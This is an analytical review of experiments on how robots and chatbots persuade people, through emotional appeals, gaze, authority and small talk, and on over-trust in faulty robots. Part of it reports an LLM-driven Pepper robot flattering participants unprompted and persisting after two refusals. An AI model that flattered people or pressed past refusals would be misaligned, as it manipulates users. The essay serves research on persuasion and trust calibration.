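*Combining Robotic Persuasive Strategies* (Ham, Cuijpers and Cabibihan, 2015) tested whether a robot storyteller could influence a moral judgement. A NAO robot told Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which a shepherd boy lies to the villagers for fun and loses his flock when a wolf really comes. Listeners then rated the boy from −3 to +3 on nine scales, such as bad to good and unfriendly to friendly. The researchers took a lower rating to mean that the fable had been more persuasive.

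To design the robot's behaviour, the researchers filmed a professional actor telling the fable to two people and copied 21 of his gestures and eight of his gaze movements. The robot cupped its hands to its mouth to shout "Wolf!" and swung its arms when the villagers came running. These gestures mostly illustrate events, so the experiment tests lively delivery more than emotional expression.

Sixty-four people, mainly students and researchers in Singapore and their friends and family, heard the fable in pairs. The robot either gestured or kept its arms still, and either looked at the two listeners in turn or stared at a point between them. The analysis covers 48 of the 64 people.

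| Average rating of the boy | No gaze | Gaze |
|---|---|---|
| No gestures | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Gestures | 0.95 | 0.07 |

On average across both rows of the table, listeners judged the boy more harshly when the robot looked at them (0.26 against 0.61, p = 0.03). Ham and colleagues conclude that gaze makes a robot more persuasive, but the whole advantage comes from the robots that gestured. When the robot didn't gesture, listeners judged the boy slightly less harshly if it looked at them, though the difference was not significant.

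The clearest result is that gesturing without gaze made the robot less persuasive, as participants judged the boy significantly more mildly than with either of the versions next to it in the table. The robot that used both cues had the lowest average, but it was not significantly more persuasive than the robot that used neither. These results count against the view that each additional human-like cue makes a robot more influential.

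Ham and colleagues suggest that a robot that gestures while looking at somebody else seems to be trying to persuade that other person. This doesn't fit their set-up very well, because the robot without gaze looked only at the gap between the listeners. Perhaps energetic gestures with a motionless head just looked odd, but listeners' ratings of the robot on the Godspeed questionnaire did not differ significantly between versions. The ratings also provide no evidence that gaze worked by making the robot more likeable.

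The experiment has three weaknesses, which differ in how much they matter.

The exclusions are the least serious problem. Ham and colleagues dropped 16 people who were wrong about whether the robot had looked at them. Dropping people because of something they report after the experiment can undo the benefit of random assignment, since those who notice a robot's gaze may be more attentive in other ways. However, the full sample of 64 showed the same pattern.

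Testing in pairs is more of a problem. Two people who hear a fable side by side may laugh or frown together, which makes their ratings more alike than those of strangers, but the analysis treated the ratings as independent. If ratings within pairs were correlated at 0.3, the 64 participants would provide only as much information as about 49 people tested alone ($64/1.3$). The p-values would then be too low, although the interaction between gaze and gesture (p = 0.001) would probably still be significant after a correction.

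The ratings are hard to interpret. Every group's average rating of the boy was slightly above neutral, so no group condemned him on average. Participants rated him only after hearing the fable, so the experiment can't show that it changed anyone's view of lying. Listeners may also have pitied the boy for losing all his sheep, and even someone who fully accepted the moral would have little reason to call him "unfriendly" or "unpleasant". Asking listeners directly how wrong it is to lie would have measured persuasion better.

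### A robot that needs a new eye

In an experiment published in 2016, the robot head Emys told students in Portugal that it had a faulty left eye and would soon be replaced by a new robot. Reeti's story was also about a robot in danger of replacement, but Emys asked its listeners for help, requesting money to repair the eye. The donation was imaginary, so students could be generous without spending any money.

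Emys told the story with either a sad or a joyful face, and half of the students made small talk with it first. Forty-two people took part, but the researchers excluded the only native English speaker because the robot spoke English and hearing one's own language might affect a listener emotionally. That left 41 people, or about ten for each of the four versions.

Students who made small talk with the robot scored significantly higher on a trust questionnaire, averaging 64 compared with 50 for those who did not. They also pledged 579 euros in total, roughly 28 each, compared with 126 euros, roughly 6 each, from the other students. But individual pledges varied so widely that this difference was not statistically significant.

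The trust result is less certain because Emys reacted to each pledge before the student filled in the final questionnaire. It looked happy and thanked students who pledged at least 20 euros, and looked sad and complained to those who pledged less. If a larger share of the students who had chatted with Emys received thanks, that could have raised their group's trust scores even if the small talk had no direct effect.

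The robot's face made no significant difference to trust or donations. The paper's statistics for trust are inconsistent, since it gives a p-value of 0.43 but its t-value of 1.95 implies about 0.06. Neither p-value is significant, but 0.06 is much closer.

Students also failed to recognise the joyful face: only one of those who saw it described the robot as joyful, and two thought it was sad. Most students who saw the sad face recognised it, although four took it for neutral. The experiment therefore compared a sad face with an ambiguous one, so it can't show what happens when a robot smiles through a sad story, the kind of mismatch that Appel and colleagues tested.

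According to the abstract, trust was highest when the robot began with small talk and its face matched the story, but the data don't support the claim about the face. With small talk, the average trust score was 63.9 for the sad face and 63.95 for both faces together, so the joyful face must have scored about 64 as well. The sad face scored much lower without small talk (43.4), which suggests that small talk helped the sad robot.

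In *FIDES* (2017), Paradeda, Hashemian and colleagues reanalysed these results and added an experiment in which 40 people heard the same appeal from NAO, which used sad or joyful gestures. Trust was slightly higher without small talk (81.6) than with it (80.8). The difference was tiny, though just significant (p = 0.048), and the benefit of small talk in the first experiment did not carry over to NAO.

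Pledges to NAO differed significantly between the four versions (p = 0.032). Paradeda and colleagues count this as evidence that emotional gestures and small talk influence people. But they don't report which version raised the most, so the result can't support their prediction that a sad robot telling a sad story does best. They also acknowledge that people found the robots' emotions hard to read.

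In a further analysis published in 2019, the same group reported that a robot with a body, a sad face and sad gestures had more influence on women's trust. If the analysis used the same participants, it included 28 women across eight versions of the experiment, or three or four per version. Differences between groups that small can easily arise by chance.

### Steering a listener's choices

The same laboratory in Lisbon then moved to interactive stories, which let researchers observe many decisions from each person. In *A Persuasive Storyteller Robot*, by Paradeda, Ferreira and colleagues, the robot Emys narrates a story in which the listener rules a medieval country under threat of invasion and repeatedly chooses between two buttons on a touchscreen. At each choice, Emys looks at the listener, then at both buttons, and finally rests its gaze on the one it is meant to persuade the listener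 to press.

Four people tried the system in a pilot study. They enjoyed the story, and most did not realise that the robot was trying to persuade them. They may simply have missed the cue, because when the buttons appeared they read them first and looked up only after the robot had finished moving, though subtle influence is also possible. The sample was too small to test whether the robot had influenced any choices, and the team used the pilot to redesign the system.

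In the new version, listeners first said which option they intended to choose. The robot then responded, and they made their final decision. This measures persuasion better because the researchers can see when someone changes their mind.

The team also wanted the robot to seem assertive. In *Communicating Assertiveness in Robotic Storytellers* (Paradeda, 2018), 37 people watched eight videos of a robot telling a short story with different combinations of posture, pitch and speaking speed. Posture and pitch significantly affected how assertive the robot seemed. The study measured people's impressions of the robot, not its influence on them.

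In the largest experiment in the series, two Emys robots advised 61 people, who made 1,220 decisions in total. People changed their intended choice in 290 of 309 cases (94 per cent) when a robot showed anger, and in 174 of 911 (19 per cent) when it showed joy. The researchers conclude that negative emotion makes a robot more persuasive.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the robot's expression changed along with its advice. The team programmed it to look angry and argue when it disagreed with a choice, and to look pleased and give encouragement when it agreed. People had more reason to reconsider when the robot objected, whatever its expression. To isolate the effect of anger, researchers would have to have the robot make the same objection with an angry face to some people and a calm face to others. The analysis also treated the 1,220 decisions as independent, although each person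 made 20 of them and some people probably changed their minds more readily than others.

A follow-up with 38 people used a single Emys robot that combined small talk, an assertive voice, gaze, facial expressions and spoken arguments. It argued for the choices that suited their personality with some listeners, and against them with others. Listeners' self-rated assertiveness had almost no correlation with whether they changed their decisions (0.05). The robot used all these techniques with everyone, so the experiment can't show whether its facial expressions contributed anything beyond its arguments.

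## Emotional appeals and compliance with a robot's requests

A robot can also ask for something without telling a story first. Such requests are easier to study than stories because the person either complies or doesn't.

When a robot makes a request, it can display emotion, for instance by crouching and covering its face, or make an emotional appeal in words, for instance by saying it would be happy if people agreed. It can do either without the other, such as pleading in a flat voice or trembling while making a neutrally worded request, but experimenters often change the words and the display together.

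Other cues, such as looking at the listener or standing close, make a robot behave like a partner in conversation without expressing any particular emotion. MIT Media Lab's *Persuasive Robotics* describes a study of more than 300 visitors to the Museum of Science in Boston, in which touch, distance and the gender the researchers gave the robot all affected how people interacted with it. So when people comply with a robot that clasps its hands to its chest, they may be responding to the emotion or just to a livelier machine.

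### Doing what a robot asks without being convinced

Someone can comply with a request without changing their mind. Refusing may feel awkward, or the request may take so little effort that it isn't worth arguing about. Some of the people who left the pleading NAO switched on, for example, did not want to act against its will.

The elaboration likelihood model, a theory from psychology, may explain why emotion can work when arguments don't. As *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) summarises it, attitudes can change by two routes. People take the central route, thinking carefully about the arguments, when they have the motivation and ability to do so. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues, such as how attractive the speaker is or how many arguments they hear. Attitudes formed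 by the peripheral route tend to be less stable.

A robot's sad face could be one of these surface cues. But the model is about attitudes, and in pure compliance a person's attitude doesn't change. "Persuasion" covers behaviour as well as attitudes, so a study can correctly report that a robot persuaded people who still privately disagreed with it.

### The jelly-bean experiments

Saunderson and Nejat (2019), in *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess*, asked 200 people to estimate the number of jelly beans in a jar. Two robots, Leia and Luke, suggested different numbers and competed to influence the answer. The researchers had designed ten strategies for them, each combining words with movement. U of T Engineering, the engineering faculty at the University of Toronto, describes four:

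- A critical robot told people they would be idiots not to take its guess.
- A friendly robot said "please" and "thank you".
- A logical robot said that its computer vision system could detect the number of beans, and pointed at the jar repeatedly as if counting.
- An emotional robot said, "It would make me happy if you used my guess", and clutched its hands to its chest.

The emotional and logical strategies did best, with the emotional one slightly ahead. Saunderson had expected the logical strategy to be more effective. He noticed that people responded to the emotional robot with "oohs" and "awws".

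The study had 200 participants and ten strategies, so about 20 people saw each strategy, or 40 if the two robots always used different ones. Part of the top strategy's lead over the other nine was probably due to luck. Saunderson and Nejat called the study exploratory and recommended further research on the top two.

Saunderson and Nejat (2022) then compared the emotional and logical strategies directly in *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction*. One robot made either an emotional or a logical appeal while the other behaved neutrally. The emotional strategy had significantly more influence than both the logical strategy and the neutral behaviour. This is better evidence than the first study because the researchers had chosen the comparison in advance.

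It is less clear whether the emotional robot changed people's beliefs. A person who believes that a robot can count beans with its camera has a reason to revise their estimate. But a robot's happiness is no evidence about the jar, so someone who adopts its number to please it may still privately believe their own. The researchers could check this by asking for a second, private estimate and paying people for accuracy. If only the logical robot had changed beliefs, the private estimates would stay close to its number but move away from the emotional robot's number, back towards people's original estimates.

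Few people have a firm opinion about the contents of a jar of sweets, and very little was at stake if they followed bad advice. The difference could also be statistically significant without being large. The result is reasonable evidence that a plea can influence a decision when people are unsure and don't much care, but it gives little reason to expect the same when a robot asks for money or gives medical advice.

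The follow-up found no significant differences in influence by age or between men and women, but it did find one by occupation. People in business, engineering and the physical sciences moved closer to the robots' suggestions than people in the life sciences and humanities. Engineers may have trusted a robot's ability to count more, which would explain why they followed a logical robot but not why they would want to please an emotional one. Because the study compared several characteristics, the one difference could also be due to chance.

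### Robots in charge

A robot could also try to get its way by claiming authority. In Saunderson and Nejat's *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), people did difficult attention and memory tasks, and a robot tried to persuade them to switch to its suggested answers. The robot was Pepper, according to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, and the researchers introduced it as either an authority figure or a helpful peer. It also controlled money and either rewarded or penalised participants.

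Pepper was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority, contrary to what the researchers expected from studies of people. It was also more persuasive when offering rewards than when threatening penalties. Saunderson and Nejat explain the effect of rewards with prospect theory, which holds that people usually prefer the safer option when they stand to gain and take more risks when they stand to lose. On this account, participants who could win money presumably followed the robot more because they saw its suggestion as safer than their own answer. But they may just have liked the robot more when it offered money.

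It is uncertain why authority failed. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* suggests that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel threatened by it. The second explanation would be reactance, people's resistance when they feel their freedom to choose is under pressure. The aversion to the authoritative robot seemed especially strong among men, whom earlier studies had found more defiant towards authority figures.

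The authoritative robot was less persuasive than the friendly one, but Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that most people in the authority group had followed the robot's hints by the end of the study.

### A frightened guide

The emotional jelly-bean robot asked for a favour. A robot's fear can instead warn people about danger, which gives them a reason of their own to comply. Moshkina (2012), in *Improving Request Compliance through Robot Affect*, tested this with a NAO robot that guided people around a mock disaster site at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Each participant played an inspector at the scene of a recent explosion, complete with debris and police barriers. The tour went as follows:

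1. The robot greeted the participant and began to describe the site as it walked along a raised platform.
2. The overhead lights went out. The robot stopped, said this was unexpected and carried on.
3. It pointed at the accident site and said that something was wrong.
4. It told the participant that the structure was no longer sound and that "we need to evacuate immediately". This was an indirect request to leave.
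5. It turned towards the door and said, "Please proceed to the exit."

The words were the same for everyone. In the control version, the robot showed no emotion. In the nervous version, after the lights went out, it lowered its head, glanced from side to side, clenched its hands and spoke faster and at a higher pitch. In the frightened version, it did all this and, after pointing at the site, crouched with one hand in front of its face.

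| | Control | Nervous | Nervous and frightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' nervousness afterwards (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Participants who moved at the indirect request | 0 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 13 |
| Average time from direct request to a floor marker (seconds) | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Participants who walked past the marker | 50% | over 70% | over 75% |

The differences are in the same direction on every measure, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks from the table. The times did not differ significantly across the three groups (p < 0.09), but they did in Moshkina's planned comparison of the control group with the two emotional groups combined (p < 0.044). She did not test the difference in how far people walked.

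The most striking result came after the indirect request, when eight of the 27 people with an emotional robot moved towards the exit straight away, compared with none of the 14 in the control group. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.035. Most of the eight then stopped and asked the robot what to do next, so the emotional display seems to have made them more alert rather than causing them to flee.

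The shorter times may partly be the same finding counted twice, because Moshkina measured them from the direct request, when those eight people had already taken a few steps towards the exit.

She gives two reasons why fear might help. People may treat the robot's fear as a sign of danger, or they may catch the feeling through emotional contagion and take their own unease as evidence that something is wrong. People who met the frightened robot did report significantly more nervousness than the control group, but concluding that the building was unsafe could also have made them nervous without contagion. The experiment also had no version in which the robot moved just as much without looking afraid.

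### Bodily and vocal cues

Moshkina's robot changed its body language and voice together. In *Designing Persuasive Robots*, Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012) tested the effect of each. In an experiment with 32 people, a robot made suggestions with bodily cues, vocal cues, both or neither. People followed its suggestions more when it used either kind of cue than when it used neither, and bodily cues had more effect than vocal ones.

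This result is about social cues in general, since a robot can gesture and look at its listener while making a suggestion without expressing any emotion. But the result does suggest that some of the effect of an "emotional" robot could come from its movement. The study tested four versions with 32 people, so its ranking of body over voice is also far from settled.

James, Watson and MacDonald (2018), in *Artificial Empathy in Social Robots*, studied the voice alone. They added emotion to a robot's synthetic speech so that it would sound empathic. Listeners recognised the empathy and preferred this voice to a standard robotic one, but the experiment didn't test whether people would take more advice from it. They might not, since the emotionally aligned NAO seemed more empathic but didn't clearly change students' opinions.

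### When an emotional appeal backfires

An appeal backfires when it moves people's attitudes in the opposite direction from the one intended. Some psychologists expect this when the appeal doesn't match the basis of the attitude. According to the matching hypothesis, emotional appeals work better on attitudes based on feelings, and logical appeals on attitudes based on reasons.

*Would you trust a robot with your mental health?* (Alam, Johnston and colleagues, 2021) tested the hypothesis online with 115 people. Participants rated the idea of robot psychologists on four scales and wrote their opinion of it. They then watched a video, about a minute long, in which Pepper argued that robots should do this work, and rated the idea again. In the emotional video, Pepper told the story of Lisa, a severely depressed woman who had lost her child and whose first two counsellors had given up on her.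 In the logical video, Pepper gave four reasons why a robot would do the job well, such as being immune to other people's negative emotions.

The first author classified about 70 per cent of the written opinions as based on feelings and the rest as based on reasons. An opinion that weighed pros and cons counted as reasoned, while one that rejected the idea outright counted as emotional. The effect of the two appeals differed significantly between these groups (p = 0.014). The researchers then analysed people who had become more favourable separately from those who had become less favourable. The table shows the average change in each case, out of a possible 24 points.

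| Basis of opinion | Direction of change | Emotional appeal | Logical appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | More favourable | +5.3 | +2.2 |
| Feelings | Less favourable | −4.2 | −5.2 |
| Reasons | More favourable | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| Reasons | Less favourable | −7.1 | −3.3 |

The last row shows the backfire result: among people with reasoned opinions who turned against robot psychologists, those who had heard the emotional appeal turned further (p = 0.04). That comparison involves only 17 people and sorts them by how they responded, which undoes the benefit of random assignment. It could show such a gap even if each appeal put off the same number of people, and it leaves out everyone with a reasoned opinion who was won over. The overall difference between the groups includes everyone and is better evidence that the two appeals suit different people.

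The videos differed in accent and content as well as emotion. Pepper told Lisa's story in a synthetic Indian English voice and gave its four reasons in a British one, because earlier tests had suggested that this combination would bring out the contrast. Some listeners may have been responding to the accent. Lisa's story also hints at self-harm, and a careful listener might reasonably decide from that detail that someone in her condition needs a human being. The same listener might have reached that conclusion from an unemotional case report.

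Neither appeal did well overall. After watching a robot advocate for robot psychologists in a one-minute video, people were slightly less keen on them than before. Ratings fell by an average of about 1.2 points across the whole sample, with a drop of 0.21 among men and 2.43 among women.

### Reactance to a robot's face

Reactance is the anger and resistance that can make persuasion backfire, changing attitudes in the wrong direction. Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, measured reactance while 72 people played a game with SociBot, a robot with an animated face projected onto its head. Players made a drink for an alien over ten rounds. In each round they could choose ingredients themselves or let the robot choose.

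The robot gave its advice in forceful language, such as "You are obliged to pick the third design". Its eyebrows and lips turned up for half of the players and down for the others. People tend to trust human faces with upturned eyebrows and lips. The robot's features were fixed, but a face with lowered brows and a downturned mouth looks rather like a cross face.

| Average | Upturned face | Downturned face |
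|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot, by questionnaire (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 4.38 |
| Reactance score | 1.07 | 1.91 |
| Rounds in which players let the robot choose, out of 10 | 5.31 | 4.25 |

All three differences were significant, though the last only just. The difference in reactance came from anger, which was about 1.5 points higher on a five-point scale when the robot had the downturned face. Players did not report significantly more negative thoughts about that robot.

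Players who felt more reactance reported much less trust in the robot (a correlation of −0.74) but, more surprisingly, let it choose about as often as other players did (−0.02). With 72 people, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.21, so a weak link remains possible but a strong one doesn't.

The rules of the game may explain this. Letting the robot choose cost one extra credit and a correct answer earned four, so using the robot paid off only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points. A player who found the robot rude but well informed had good reason to keep using it. Players also learned the right answers only at the end, so they couldn't check during the game whether the robot deserved their trust.

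Ghazali and colleagues found that liking accounted for the face's effects on both reported trust and reactance. Players also considered the upturned face much more attractive. A pleasant face may therefore have made the forceful language easier to forgive without making the advice seem any better.

### Robots that compose their own arguments

In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the robot's lines in advance. A robot that runs on a language model can answer objections and adjust its case to the listener. *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a Pepper robot connected to GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since far surpassed. Twelve people divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects and 400 grams of food among five types of ingredient. After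 each division, the robot argued for the option the person had given the least to, and the person could then question it and decide again.

People made the change the robot suggested in 22 of 36 cases (61 per cent). They did so most often with food (9 of 12) and least often with charities (6 of 12). The robot usually asked for little, such as moving ten francs. One participant said the robot was not persuasive at all but followed all three of its suggestions. The researchers compared questionnaires from before and after the session and found no sign that people's general attitudes to the three topics had changed.

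The study is too small to establish that participants complied with the robot without changing their attitudes. It also had no group that reconsidered its choices without hearing from the robot. The robot always argued for a more even division, which participants might have chosen anyway when a researcher asked them to think again.

The study also provides little evidence about emotion, because the researchers had instructed the robot to use logical arguments. It added some warmth without being told to, regularly complimenting people on their questions and choices whether or not they agreed with it. In one conversation it kept pressing its case after two clear refusals, and in two others it gave up despite instructions to persist. Such variation makes it hard to give every participant the same treatment. To test emotional appeals in this set-up, researchers would need to instruct the model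 to plead with some people and reason with others, then check the transcripts to see whether it had.

### Requests that matter outside the laboratory

Researchers often justify work on persuasive robots by saying the robots could improve people's health, for example by getting them to take their medicine. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of robots that promote exercise, healthier eating, taking medication and other healthy behaviour. It sorts the robots' techniques into four groups: coaching, counselling, social influence and ways of strengthening persuasion.

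The most common coaching techniques don't depend on emotion. The robots gave people feedback on their performance in 23 studies, instructions in 19 and suggestions in 15. One robot told people, "It would be a good idea to drink some water now". A person who has already decided to exercise may need a reminder or a demonstration more than an emotional appeal.

Xu and colleagues also explain why laboratory results may not carry over to real homes. People change their health habits slowly and often relapse, and social robots are expensive, fragile and hard to keep running outside the laboratory. The jelly-bean experiments measured a single decision by someone who had just met the robot, so they don't show whether its charm would still work after dozens of requests to take a pill.

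### A gloomy chatbot

Some of the most detailed recent evidence on emotional requests comes from a study of chatbots rather than robots. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for three minutes with a chatbot that asked them to support a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had one of eight personalities, each combining optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational traits. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

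Participants trusted the pessimistic chatbots less than the optimistic ones, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking to them, yet tended to donate more to them. The difference in donations was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and small, accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation. The researchers had predicted that optimism would raise more money. When they compared all eight personalities at once, donations did not differ significantly (p = 0.07).

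If the effect is real, it is hard to explain. People who trusted a chatbot more, or thought it more competent, tended to give more. Based on the study's figures, the pessimistic chatbots' lower trust and competence scores should have reduced donations by about 55 cents per person. Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimistic language makes people feel bad, and that this increases compliance. But participants who felt better after the chat gave more, by about 52 cents for each point on the mood scale, which counts against this explanation. Perhaps the pessimistic chatbots made the animals' situation seem more urgent, although people did not report significantly more empathy for the cause after talking to them.

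In contrast to the jelly-bean result, emotional chatbots did not raise significantly more money than rational ones. This may be partly because people couldn't always tell the two kinds apart. In a separate check, only 38 to 49 per cent of people recognised the pessimistic rational chatbots as rational, perhaps because talk of dying animals sounds emotional even with statistics. The requests also differed, in that the jelly-bean robot said that agreeing would make it happy, while the chatbots appealed on behalf of wildlife.

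The chatbot's results may also not carry over to robots because it had no body. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people complied more with a physical robot than with an agent that had no body, so a gloomy robot might have a larger effect than a gloomy chatbot. The closest test with a robot, Emys's appeal for a new eye, showed no sign of a larger effect, but the test was too small to rule one out.

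## Over-trust in expressive robots that make mistakes

In most of the experiments on compliance, a mistake by the robot would have had few consequences. But following a robot that makes mistakes can be harmful, and an appealing manner may make the mistakes easier to overlook.

### Trust, reliance and over-trust

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) follow a 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is an act, such as accepting a robot's answer or walking where it points. People sometimes rely on a robot they distrust because they have no better option.

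Over-trust means relying on a robot's advice or actions more than its reliability warrants. It is separate from depending on a robot for comfort. Researchers use the word in different ways, and Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues say in *Overtrusting robots* that the field lacks a shared framework for it. The remedy is calibration, which Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) describe as adjusting trust to a robot's actual performance and reliability. They warn that poor calibration at the least lowers performance and at worst injures people. In *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) suggest that children, parents and other caregivers could over-trust healthcare robots.

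Suppose a robot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right, and a user goes along with 90 of its answers. If the user can't tell the good answers from the bad ones, they will accept about 54 of the 60 right answers and 36 of the 40 wrong ones. They also reject four wrong answers, which gives them the right answer to those questions, so they end up with 58 right. In general, the user's accuracy is

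$$A = r\,h + (1-r)(1-f)$$

where $r$ is the robot's reliability, $h$ is the share of its right answers that the user accepts and $f$ is the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. Here $r$ is 0.6, and $h$ and $f$ are both 0.9.

Whether this is over-trust depends on how well the user would do alone. Someone who would have got 75 questions right over-trusts the robot, because listening to it loses them 17. Someone who behaves the same way but would otherwise have guessed, and got 50 right, gains 8. This second user is not over-trusting the robot, since they would do slightly better still by accepting everything it said.

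To show over-trust, a study has to measure how reliable the robot is, what the user could do instead of relying on it, and what the user actually chooses. A trust questionnaire measures none of these. For example, the students who rated the robot Emys as more trustworthy after small talk had no way of knowing how reliable it was.

Even when an experiment measures what people do, it may not show whether they trust a robot too much. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, had 32 people play a trust game with Furhat, a robot with a projected face. A player hands over some tokens, the tokens multiply, and the partner decides how many to return. Each player saw eight versions of the robot's face. On average, they rated the round-eyed faces 4.3 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the narrow-eyed faces 3.7, and they risked more tokens on the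 round-eyed faces. But they never found out how many tokens the robot returned, so we can't tell whether they trusted the round-eyed faces too much or the narrow-eyed faces too little.

### Following a faulty guide in a fire

People can rely heavily on a faulty robot that shows no emotion at all. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot they had just watched make mistakes. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure:

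1. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led the participant to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. In some sessions it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.
2. The participant closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm.
3. When the participant opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit up in red, with white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the participant had come in by was marked with exit signs.

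All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. With a group that small, the true rate could be as low as about 75 per cent, but even that would be high after such a mistake.

It is less clear that following the robot was a mistake. It pointed to a real exit, and the familiar route was full of smoke, so a sensible person might have gone the other way without any robot. The follow-up sessions are better evidence of over-trust. In some, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Some headed for the dark room even though furniture blocked it. But the institute counts 42 volunteers in total, which leaves only 16 for all the follow-up sessions.

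The researchers suggest that people under time pressure treated the robot as an authority. Authority seems to have the opposite effect in calmer conditions, where a Pepper robot introduced as an authority figure was less persuasive than one introduced as a peer. Wagner argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that emergencies make people tense and confused, so they react to a robot without considering its performance. This fits the institute's report that people in earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

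The participants may also not have believed the fire was real. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered other explanations: people may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that it is difficult to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment.

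Robinette's robot is a useful baseline because it had lights and pointing arms but displayed no emotion. Everyone followed it, though, so an expressive robot couldn't have attracted more followers, and an evacuation like this one can't show whether emotion makes over-trust worse. To detect an effect of emotion, researchers need a task in which people sometimes refuse a plain robot's instructions.

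Emotional expression could plausibly have two effects on how people trust a robot that makes mistakes. It could hide the robot's unreliability, because people who warm to the robot may forgive its errors and go on following it when they shouldn't. An honest display of error or doubt could instead help people judge when to follow the robot, by giving them information they would otherwise lack. Some displays may have the first effect and others the second.

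### A robot that drops an egg and apologises

In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher and her colleagues had 21 people make a pretend omelette with three versions of the same humanoid robot, which passed them polystyrene eggs. One version worked silently and dropped nothing. Another was also silent but dropped an egg, then tried a different way of handing it over. The third asked whether the participant was ready before each handover, and when it dropped an egg, it looked sad, apologised and said it would try something different. Everyone worked with all three, in varying order.

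| | Silent, no mistake | Silent, drops an egg | Expressive, drops an egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 2.00 | 2.66 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| Participants who would give it the job | 6 | 0 | 15 |

Dropping an egg significantly lowered trust in the silent robot. The expressive robot dropped one too, but people trusted it about as much as the robot that made no mistake. They also preferred the expressive robot, even though it took about 50 per cent longer and its speech recognition failed in at least nine of the 21 sessions.

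The participants may have had good reasons for their choice, even though it looks as if the robot's expressiveness hid its unreliability. A robot that announces what it is about to do is easier to work with, and one participant said the silent robots made them nervous about when to hold out a hand. All they lost through the mistake was a polystyrene egg. They also did not trust the expressive robot blindly, since their average trust in it was below the midpoint of the scale.

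The preference is a little uncertain. If people had been indifferent between the expressive robot and the faultless silent one, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Some participants may have sympathised with the robot, which asked at the end whether it had got the job, and one wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad. But participants made their final choice on a questionnaire, so they could turn the robot down without telling it.

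The experiment can't separate the effect of the sad face from that of the speech. A robot that said in a flat voice that it had dropped the egg and would change its grip would have given people the same information without the emotion. The experiment also didn't include an expressive robot that made no mistakes, so we can't tell how much dropping the egg reduced people's trust in the expressive version.

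### Repairing trust on a mock building site

Naderi and colleagues tracked how trust changed as a robot succeeded and failed. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task, the robot fetched foam blocks for a wall the student was building. In the other, it went to the storage area and counted the remaining bricks. In each task it succeeded once and showed a glad face, then failed once, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

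The students filled in a trust questionnaire at each stage. Before meeting the robot, they scored it 65.3 out of 100 on average.

| Average trust (0 to 100) | Fetching blocks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success and a glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After a sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

After the apology, students regained 44 per cent of the trust lost in the fetching task ($8.6/19.5$) and 38 per cent of that lost in the counting task ($7.7/20.1$). But every student saw the sad face and heard the apology, so the apology may not have caused the recovery. Their annoyance might have faded within a few minutes anyway. A group whose robot failed and then stood silently for the same length of time would have shown how much trust returns without an apology.

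The questionnaire's trust score also covers more than reliability. Its 14 items include whether the robot is friendly, supportive and pleasant to interact with, so an apology can raise the total just by making the robot more likeable. Most of the recovery was in likeability. In the fetching task, scores for warmth and interaction recovered to the high 70s, above where they had started, while scores for competence and consistency rose from the low 50s to the low 60s.

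The smaller rise, in students' ratings of the robot's competence, is more worrying because the robot had only apologised between the two measurements and had done nothing to show that it was more competent. If a comparison group confirmed that the apology caused the rise, it would be evidence that expression can hide unreliability.

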